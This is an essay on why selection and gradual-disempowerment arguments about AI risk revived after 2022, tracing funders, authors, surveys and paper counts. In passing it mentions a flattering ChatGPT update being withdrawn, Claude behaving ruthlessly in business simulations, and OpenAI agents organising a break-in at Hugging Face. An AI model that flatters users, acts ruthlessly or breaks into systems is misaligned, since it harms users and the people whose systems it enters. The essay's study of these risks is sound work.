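Almost none of this evidence existed when selection arguments regained attention. Vallinder and Hughes published the earliest of these experiments on evolving language-model agents in December 2024, more than a year and a half after Hendrycks's paper and over three years after Critch's post. Older cases, such as the 2010 crash and the hide-and-seek experiment, had shown that automated systems can surprise people when they interact, but not that a market can select for traits its customers don't want.

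The arguments partly prompted the experiments. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper and the exchange between Boudry and Müller's group, and say that such warnings are still "largely made in the abstract". They designed their market to provide a concrete case, three and a half years after the warning that reached the widest audience.

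## The groups and reports that carried the argument

Organisations may partly explain why the argument spread in 2023. The experiments came too late to explain it. Before 2022, most people who made selection arguments wrote as individuals. By the end of that year, three organisations interested in competition or in groups of AI systems had money and staff. They could pay for research, teach courses and persuade dozens of academics to put their names to a single report.

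### Money before the papers

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the oldest of the three, supports research on how people, machines and organisations can cooperate. A commentary in *Nature* announced it on 4 May 2021, the same spring as Critch's post about the production web. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, the foundation's $15 million came from a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and now called Macroscopic Ventures.

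Allan Dafoe, a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk. He is one of two senior Google DeepMind researchers on the foundation's current board, which also includes Microsoft's chief scientific officer. An early version of the foundation's website listed Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a prospective trustee, but he isn't on the current board.

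Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records four grants to it, totaling about $12.5 million.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, November 2022 | $5.16 million |
| General support, 2023 | $4.03 million |
| Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes | $1.43 million |
| Exit grant, October 2023 | $1.87 million |

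Open Philanthropy's grants to the center show that it valued the center's work in general, but not that it endorsed or rejected the selection argument. The first grant came four months before Hendrycks published his paper on natural selection. An exit grant, which is normally a funder's last payment to an organisation, came seven months after the paper. None of the grant descriptions mentions evolution or competition among AI systems. Open Philanthropy describes the fellowship, for example, as being for philosophers working on any topic related to AI safety. The center also runs a computing cluster for about 20 research labs.

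The third organisation is the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group at Charles University in Prague. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak set it up in 2022, with a nonprofit alongside it that could pay competitive salaries. Its host is a small institute whose experts include evolutionary biologists, statistical physicists and cultural anthropologists. Its early funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

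All three groups had backers before March 2023, so their first funders weren't reacting to the wider attention that followed Hendrycks's paper. The funding is more plausibly a cause of the revival than a result of it. But the funders paid for broad programmes in which selection was one topic among many, and nobody can say whether the authors would have written the same papers without the money.

### A statement that named no mechanism

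The Center for AI Safety became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, which is probably one reason so many people could sign it. Bengio, for example, had just published an essay on how "rogue AIs" might arise, which focused on a single misaligned system. The statement therefore raised the standing of extinction risk as a whole, and helped the selection argument only indirectly, by drawing attention to an organisation whose director had published that argument two months earlier.

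The center then put the argument into a textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The book covers evolutionary pressures in its opening overview and again in a chapter on collective action problems. These two passages take up about 18 of its 490 or so pages, while the chapter on making single AI systems safe takes up 61. The argument is a small part of the book even though Hendrycks is the argument's best-known advocate. The rest of the collective action chapter does, however, deal with competition in other ways.

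The textbook appeared online in 2024 and in print the following year. In *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety announced a free course based on it, with nine weeks of group discussions and a four-week project. Smith (2025) reports in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that more than 500 students had used the book in the course by June 2025. That is a small audience, but the center designed the course partly for people considering a career in the field.

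### Harm with nobody to blame

Two weeks after the statement, *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) included the argument in a general scheme of AI risks. The paper sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible. Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who ask yes-or-no questions about a possible accident until every case fits a category.

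| Question, in order | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

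If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is state weaponization. The scheme covers all cases by construction, but Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't make it useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover all cases. They defend their scheme on the grounds that it reveals risks that other schemes miss. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed in an earlier classification that the creators of an AI system share one intention, so his scheme couldn't cover harm from several systems that different people built for different purposes.

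The first category also includes harms that don't involve selection. In one of its two stories, employers use a public algorithm to predict which applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm and focus on the unemployed, and news of the resulting arrests makes the predictions look even worse for them. Nobody intended this harm, but it comes from feedback rather than from one variant displacing another.

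The second story is Critch's production web of automated companies, which does involve selection. Some people think humans could always switch such a web off, but Critch and Russell reply that people might depend on it for food and water. They compare this to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and so end up protecting the trees. Critch and Russell suggest regulating algorithms somewhat as the United States regulates food. A food regulator can protect diners from a slow build-up of lead that they can't guard against themselves, because the small amount in any one meal does no noticeable harm.

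Stuart Russell's name on *TASRA* probably mattered as much as the paper's scheme. He co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, and in 2019 he had proposed modelling the relationship between humanity and its machines as one person and one machine. *TASRA* quotes that proposal and calls such a view "not enough". Critch had already made the argument in 2020 and 2021, so his part in the paper was no surprise. For Russell it was a change of emphasis, though he was still concerned about single systems.

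### Catastrophe without a takeover

In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two types of existential risk from AI. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds from smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and reinforce one another until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

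Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that harms could gradually accumulate into an existential catastrophe removed an obstacle to taking selection seriously. Selection takes many rounds, so anyone who assumes that such a catastrophe must be sudden will tend to dismiss it. The hypothesis isn't itself a selection argument, because a single company with no rivals could cause all of the harms.

"Gradual Disempowerment", which appeared a year later, does combine a slow catastrophe with selection among institutions. Its authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They published it on its own website, with separate pages on the economy, culture and the state, and presented a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Earlier selection arguments had seldom appeared at venues that machine learning researchers routinely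 follow.

### A small circle of authors

The number of publications makes the argument's support look broader than it was, because many people appear in several of them. Krueger, the clearest case, wrote the ARCHES agenda with Critch in 2020, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" and endorsed Hendrycks's textbook.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks has 44 authors. The foundation's website lists at least 10 of them as staff, trustees, advisers or affiliates. One of them, Jesse Clifton, is a trustee of the foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the foundation. Kulveit and Gavenčiak are among the report's major contributors, and Kasirzadeh is among its advisers.

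The 44 authors don't necessarily all endorse the selection argument. Hammond and colleagues state that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim, and selection pressures take up about four of the report's 48 or so main pages. Seven of the authors had positions at Google DeepMind, but the same disclaimer applies to their employer.

Critch, Krueger and Dafoe had all written about competition or structural risk before 2022. Russell moved towards the subject afterwards. Hendrycks seems to have done so too, since he was previously known for technical work, including MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Kasirzadeh and Duvenaud also became prominent in the discussion only after 2022. The revival brought in new people, including some with strong reputations in machine learning, but it was closely linked to the earlier discussion. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes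 one paper's citation of another weak evidence that someone reached the same conclusion independently.

Some of these authors also said that the subject had received little attention. In 2023 Critch and Russell wrote that most papers on extinction risk had focused on one misaligned system. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare and partly because even single agents presented many unsolved problems. Kulveit and colleagues had made a similar complaint a month earlier. Their agreement suggests that the argument had not yet become standard, although researchers who want attention for a topic have a reason to call it neglected.

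### Uptake by outsiders

Risk catalogues were among the first outside works to cite the new papers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risk classifications, includes *TASRA*, which its compilers found through a systematic search. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) briefly describes both *TASRA* and "Gradual Disempowerment". Inclusion shows that a paper is easy to find and fits the topic, but it doesn't show that the compilers found it convincing.

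The International AI Safety Report is a better test because it summarises the evidence for governments, and because its chair, Bengio, belongs to none of the three organisations. The first full edition, in January 2025, mentioned a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI and stop overseeing them, but most of its discussion of losing control was about AI systems that actively undermine human oversight. The 2026 edition added a section on human autonomy, which covers the effects of relying on AI, such as weaker critical thinking. This risk is gradual, but it concerns individual users. Neither edition treats selection among AI systems or firms as a separate category.

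In Anthropic's January 2026 study of disempowering conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues build on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Sharma's team expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, a columnist who lets a chatbot decide what to argue might publish five columns in the time a rival takes to write one. If newspapers pay by the column, the habit may spread, even though the columns no longer express what any person thinks. The study didn't measure this kind of competition, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

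The study was also only partly the work of outsiders. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had written "Gradual Disempowerment", while the other two worked at Anthropic. It shows that a leading laboratory was willing to work with the idea's originators and publish the result, which is stronger support than a citation but weaker than an independent endorsement.

The clearest case of outside interest is the April 2026 PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist and Steels a long-established AI researcher, and neither had belonged to the circle around Critch, Hendrycks or Kulveit. Boudry's reply in the same journal is also a sign of the argument's standing, because scientists seldom write commentaries on arguments they consider unimportant.

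Funders' calls for proposals are weaker evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted applications for research grants until January 2025 and for PhD fellowships until November 2025. Applicants could presumably have proposed work on selection, but the calls were for research on cooperation in general. The foundation had also helped to spread the argument, so its calls are little evidence of interest among other funders.

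The idea reached a general audience in the United States in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. The article explains gradual disempowerment through the imaginary owner of a hammer company, who has known the staff for years and doesn't want to dismiss them. A competitor buys robots and sells cheaper hammers, so the owner must do the same or close. The example summarizes the argument about firms fairly and shows how selection can work through the threat of bankruptcy, since the owner replaces the staff before the firm fails.

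CBS News also interviewed people outside the original group. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, was most worried about gradual disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, was more concerned that people would lose skills they no longer practise and be unable to step in when something went wrong. She recommends "strategic friction", which means adding steps that require a person to take part. A company could do this on its own, but if those steps slow its work, it would face the same kind of competition as the hammer manufacturer.

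The headline, published 21 months after the paper, implies that readers haven't heard of the scenario. Chooi likewise said that the idea was "not in the mainstream consciousness". The idea seems to have had a mixed reception among specialists too. In *is civilizational alignment on the table*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter called the site "an unfavorable environment for this line of thinking", though Critch's post had attracted dozens of links there. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work full-time on aligning cultures, markets and other systems larger or smaller than a single AI. Kulveit is one of the researchers it names. The agenda doesn't match the selection argument exactly, but the estimate gives some idea of how few people work on such questions.

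### Tests of one model at a time

Selection arguments have been taken up least in the safety frameworks that AI companies use to decide whether a model is ready for release. These frameworks generally rely on tests of what a model can do. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compared six kinds of catastrophe and noted that companies usually base their tests on three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control was one of the other three, although Chin thought people increasingly regarded it as credible.

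A developer can test how useful a model's help with a biological weapon would be by asking for it. No similar test can show whether competition will push firms to stop reviewing a model's decisions, because that depends on the firms as well as the model. Chin makes the related point that when several interacting agents cause harm, investigators can't trace it to any one of them.

An invented example shows what such tests can miss. Suppose a framework allows the release of any assistant that misleads users in fewer than 2 percent of conversations. One assistant does so in 0.5 percent and another in 1.5 percent, so both pass. They start with equal market shares, but the more misleading one grows 10 percent faster each month. After two years it has about 91 percent of the market, and the average rate across all conversations has risen from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, although neither assistant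 has changed and both still pass.

The limit still helps, because the average can never reach 2 percent while every assistant passes. A well-chosen test can therefore restrict how far selection pushes a trait that developers know how to measure. It doesn't protect against traits that nobody thought to test for, or against changes in how firms use a model once they have it. For this reason, in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues recommended testing agents in groups and running open-ended simulations of selection. That was 17 months before OpenAI's agents organised the break-in at Hugging Face.

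## Whether the revival followed evidence or a change of focus

Much of the writing about selection, including Hammond and colleagues' advice to test agents in groups, came before the evidence for it, so it is not obvious that evidence revived the argument.

The best case that the revival followed evidence is that the selection argument assumes a population of competing AI systems, and no such population existed in 2019. A careful reader then could accept every step of the argument and still set it aside. By 2025, several companies had models of similar ability, anyone could download and alter a good one, and hundreds of millions of people used chatbots. It makes sense to take a conditional argument more seriously once its conditions hold, even if nobody has yet measured the harm.

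The rival explanation is that the field's attention shifted. The argument was in print before 2022, but its audience changed a lot afterwards. Once AI became a political subject, the field hired more people to work on policy, and economists, biologists and philosophers joined the debate. These newcomers had more to say about competition than about the inside of a neural network. A manufacturer forced by competition to buy robots is also easier to explain to a government minister than a model with hidden goals. On this view, the argument would have spread even if the new data had counted against it.

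The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If evidence caused the revival | If a change of focus caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Papers follow the data | Papers come first and readers arrive later |
| Citations | Deployment and adoption data | History, biology and analogy |
| People | Sceptics change their minds and say what convinced them | Earlier advocates gain readers |
| Share | Selection gains on other AI risks | Selection grows only as fast as the field |
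| Faster AI research in 2026 | Interest falls | Interest continues |

### The order of events

Hendrycks wrote most of his paper in 2022. No company overtook GPT-4 until February 2024. Vallinder and Hughes published their experiment on evolving agents in December 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Good figures on what firms gain from AI date mostly from 2026. *TASRA* also came before all of this evidence, and "Gradual Disempowerment" came before the last two items.

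These dates rule out deployment data as the reason the early authors wrote, but later events could still explain why people listened, because a paper can become more plausible after it is finished. Hendrycks counted on this when he held his paper back until companies were visibly racing. Evidence also explains the later work better than the early papers. By the time Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in April 2026, biologists had real agents and millions of related models to write about.

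The field had been growing for years before any of this data appeared. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of research papers, found that yearly output had grown at an increasing rate since 2016, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. The same argument would have had more readers in 2023 than in 2014, regardless of what happened in the chatbot market.

### What the authors relied on

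The early papers relied mainly on history and analogy. Hendrycks used chess programs, web browsers, parasites and a fictional story. Kulveit and colleagues used oil states, the English aristocracy and a century of wage figures, along with one episode involving a real chatbot.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar argument in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that people's control over their governments is already very weak. His clearest example was North Korea, where people would have changed their form of government long ago if they had almost any say in it. This is a claim about politics, and data on AI adoption would do little to strengthen or weaken it.

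That pattern fits a change of focus, but sensible authors writing about AI that can replace nearly all human workers would also produce it, because there is no such AI yet to collect data on. A fairer test is whether authors use deployment data once they can get it, and some now do. Duvenaud helped analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and Pilgrim and colleagues built a market to see which prompts would survive in it. Nobody seems to have counted what sources are cited across the whole literature, so this comparison depends on a few prominent papers.

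### Who changed their mind

If evidence drove the revival, some former sceptics of the argument should have explained what convinced them. No prominent sceptic seems to have done so. Russell changed his emphasis in 2023, but *TASRA* defends the change with reasoning and stories about possible futures, and the product data came later.

Duvenaud's career doesn't clearly support either explanation. He told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he had been a professor in Toronto since 2016, working on deep learning, and that around 2017 he and a colleague, Roger Grosse, decided to try to contribute to AI safety. ChatGPT therefore did not draw him into the field. He later spent a year and a half at Anthropic. This history explains why he took up AI safety, but not why he turned from single systems to institutions.

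Duvenaud doesn't seem to have chosen the subject for convenience, either. In an online discussion, he called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. He thought work on treacherous turns was still underfunded too.

Critch, an early advocate, became more pessimistic. In 2021 he had put at least a 10 percent chance on cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity went extinct this century. In October 2024, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he described industries automating one after another until together they could sustain an economy without people, and humanity would then die out. He put about a 44 percent chance on this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. The two forecasts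 describe slightly different events, but the increase is large.

Critch explained his expectation in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* by predicting that a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humanity will be content with such an outcome. He went into health technology because companies that care for human bodies have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and he wants those companies to gain enough from AI to defend that interest. He may have based his prediction partly on conversations with colleagues in the industry, but adoption figures could not show whether it is right.

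The clearest case of someone citing the behaviour of real models is a researcher who became less worried about AI. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI safety researcher known as davidad explained why he now puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent. New models had surprised him by answering his test questions about wisdom well. He also argued that misaligned products don't sell, so economic selection now favours alignment. The host raised contrary evidence, including business simulations in which Claude behaved ruthlessly. Davidad's reasoning shows that selection arguments can gain standing without people becoming more pessimistic.

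*Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 specialists from around early 2024. Takeover by a misaligned system was still the most common account of catastrophe. Seven interviewees accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some others emphasised extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. The interviewer became less concerned about a takeover and more concerned about these structural risks after hearing experts talk rather than seeing new data.

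The focus explanation also has a problem, because the argument should show social scientists' influence if they brought it into fashion. Jedlička complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. draw on sociology, economics, political science and history "only superficially", and borrow a systems approach while neglecting theories of conflict. The economists, biologists and philosophers who engaged with selection arguments, such as Cowen, Szathmáry and Boudry, mostly replied to them or developed them later. Outsiders probably mattered more as readers and critics than in reviving the argument.

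### More papers or a larger share?

An argument can gain many supporters without becoming more popular relative to its rivals. In 2022, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, of whom 300 did technical research and 100 did policy, advocacy and similar work. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. These estimates are rough, partly because they leave out many academics who work on safety elsewhere, but the non-technical share seems to have grown from a quarter to nearly half.

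Selection arguments could gain standing without anyone changing their mind if non-technical people came to make up a larger share of staff. Suppose that 20 percent of non-technical staff and 5 percent of technical staff considered selection a leading risk both before and after that shift. The overall percentage who held that view would still rise.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical staff who do | 20 of 100 | 100 of 500 |
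| Technical staff who do | 15 of 300 | 30 of 600 |
| Total | 35 of 400 | 130 of 1,100 |
| Share of the field | 8.8% | 11.8% |

The number of supporters nearly quadruples, but their share rises by only three points. The Price equation also describes this case. The increase comes entirely from one group growing faster than the other, not from people changing their opinions.

Growth in a field can easily make a topic within it look revived. At the three leading machine learning conferences, AI safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 (1.0 percent of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), as judged by a language model that read every title and abstract. The 2026 count leaves out one conference that had not yet taken place. A topic that stayed at 2 percent of safety papers would have grown from about one paper to 20.

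Work on the safety of many interacting agents accounts for 45 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, or about 2%, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Some of those 45 papers probably have nothing to do with selection, and some papers in other categories may discuss it. Conferences of this kind also publish few essays about society. The count therefore can't show whether selection arguments gained support, but they clearly haven't become a large part of technical safety research.

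Much of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known connection to such an organisation or its funders, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Across AI research as a whole, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness had some of the steepest growth in papers and citations between 2020 and 2025, while work on agents also increased. Both trends would give selection arguments more potential readers.

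Funding figures show a similar expansion. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to a LessWrong overview quoted by Longterm Wiki. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors last updated in November, reports that the donor adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The guide warns that many of its sums are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace, Longview would direct about $350 million in 2026.

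Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's first funder, planned to donate $100 million in 2026, a large increase over its earlier giving. It is unclear how much of this would go to work on selection.

*Historical EA funding data* (2025) covers grants in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. It found that total grants had fallen since 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange linked to some of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. AI seemed to be displacing spending on global health, although the author later added data that changed some of the conclusions. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an early supporter of Kulveit's research group, gave about $34 million in grants, 86 percent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Donors clearly turned towards AI, but none of these sources separates funding for work on selection from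 funding for work on other AI risks, so they can't show whether selection received a growing share.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys would be the most direct measure of standing if they asked about selection, but most don't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in a late 2023 survey, between 41 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10 percent chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version asked about future AI advances in general and another about people's inability to control advanced AI. Neither asked whether one system or many competing systems would be responsible.

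*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) prints selected answers to a question about the biggest misconception in the debate. One expert named the belief that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another denied that the current approach leads to general AI. The first answer shows that at least one expert had adopted the gradual view, but selected quotations can't show how common it was.

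In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring support. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before.

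The argument ranks higher here than in the 2020 survey, which did not offer it as an option. But Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. That could happen in a single race, without any trait spreading through a population over many rounds. They also counted more than $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, a threshold far short of extinction.

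Only experts in a given risk rated it. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 27 percent, followed by the centralisation of power. Competition therefore seems to worry the people who study it more than their colleagues, which fits an idea with committed specialists and only moderate standing elsewhere.

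The experts also thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition to about 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any risk. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually weaken such measures. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting value has more room to fall, so the large reduction may not mean that the experts consider the problem unusually easy to solve.

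Some risks stayed above 10 percent even with these measures, including the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one in "Gradual Disempowerment", that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work or consent. This interpretation is reasonable, but it uses the theory to explain the experts' opinions, so citing those opinions as support for the theory would be circular.

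### After the evidence of 2026

If people took selection seriously because they had come to doubt a sudden takeoff, then signs that AI was speeding up AI research should have reduced their interest. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) still lists competitive deployment and interactions among AI systems as possible causes of catastrophe, and notes that the behaviour of a single rogue AI can't represent them all. It cites the 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside for this. But the idea had become standard background by then, and authors may keep citing such ideas for years after interest has moved on.

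Too little time has passed for papers to show a reversal, since METR published its measurement only in November. In 2026, faster research made a singleton more plausible, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed hundreds of agents acting together, which made risks from groups of AI systems look more urgent. Steady interest could result from these two influences cancelling out, so it doesn't show that people were ignoring the evidence.

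The closest thing to a direct test is a survey from February, before that summer. The organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees whether the field should spend more or less on various problems, and 59 agreed to share their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. If evidence of faster progress leads people to expect human-level AI sooner, single-system takeover may regain attention. But the survey compared different people at one time, and their views on takeover may not change when their forecasts do.

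Competition could also remain in the discussion after such a shift, as part of the older argument. One respondent wrote that competition between companies and countries means people will build superintelligence, and couldn't see how they would keep control of something so much more capable. This argument uses competition to explain why nobody stops building superintelligence, which is itself the source of the danger.

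A dispute in the comments on the survey results shows how organisers can influence a field's priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 agreed that people using AI to seize power deserved more attention, the strongest agreement in the survey. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had promoted essays on this subject beforehand. He guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays ranked highest, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including one concerned with "multi-agent/sociopolitical safety" that he considered not yet well defined. Neither selection nor gradual disempowerment was among the problems discussed in the results, so anyone who considered them the top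 priority had no obvious way to say so.

A different kind of survey could test for a reversal more directly. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel to estimate several risks, including authoritarianism, under specific assumptions about how fast AI would progress. Asking the same panel about gradual disempowerment in the same way would show whether forecasters think rapid progress makes it more or less likely.

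### ChatGPT changed the evidence and the audience

The two explanations are hard to separate because the same events often provided evidence for selection arguments and attracted readers to them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it created a large population of users whose preferences could shape AI and made millions of people curious about AI risk. Within months, rival companies were hurrying to release chatbots, which gave the arguments a visible example.

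*EA EDA*, an analysis of the Effective Altruism Forum, found that AI safety became the forum's leading topic from March 2023, probably because of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hendrycks published his paper in the same month. The surge in attention to AI safety would have brought it readers even if they had no particular interest in selection.

The discussion also shifted toward more tangible risks. *From paperclips to bombs* studied 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It compared each post with example sentences about "abstract" risks, such as nanobots turning the Earth into paperclips, and "tangible" risks, such as people tricking ChatGPT into giving harmful instructions. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent, and more cautious measures also showed an increase.

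This is good evidence that a product release can redirect a community's attention within a year, but weak evidence about selection arguments, because the tangible category mostly covers misuse by criminals and terrorists. A post about companies automating until nobody controls them doesn't fit clearly in either category. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds, so the shift seems to have come partly from existing members changing their subject, not only from newcomers.

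A LessWrong announcement, *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, attributed a surge in posts before ChatGPT partly to two AI systems from 2022, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which persuaded many readers that dangerous AI was a real prospect. Training programmes for alignment researchers began producing full-time AI safety workers at about the same time, so a count of posts can't separate the effect of the models from that of the programmes.

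The revival is best explained by a mix of causes. Authors who had little deployment data developed the argument, public events made it easier to believe, and a larger field with more policy staff gave it more readers. Evidence about particular traits and markets came later and has influenced recent experiments more than the revival itself.

### When a change of focus corrects neglect

A change of focus can correct a field's neglect of a risk, even if fashion or new funding caused the change. Before 2022, AI safety researchers concentrated on single systems partly because it was convenient, which was not evidence that a single system was the most likely cause of harm. Critch and Russell, and later Hammond and colleagues, therefore had good reason to call other possible causes neglected.

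The correction could also go too far, because new members of a field bring their own blind spots, just as its founders did. If policy researchers prefer risks that laws can address, they may give more attention to competition than to technical failures for reasons unrelated to how likely each is.

Repeating the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett with selection as a separate option would be the simplest way to find out how much opinion has changed. Answers from the original 75 respondents, along with their reasons, would show who had changed their mind and whether deployment data had persuaded them. Comparing these respondents with people who entered the field after 2022 would show how much of the revival came from newcomers. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.
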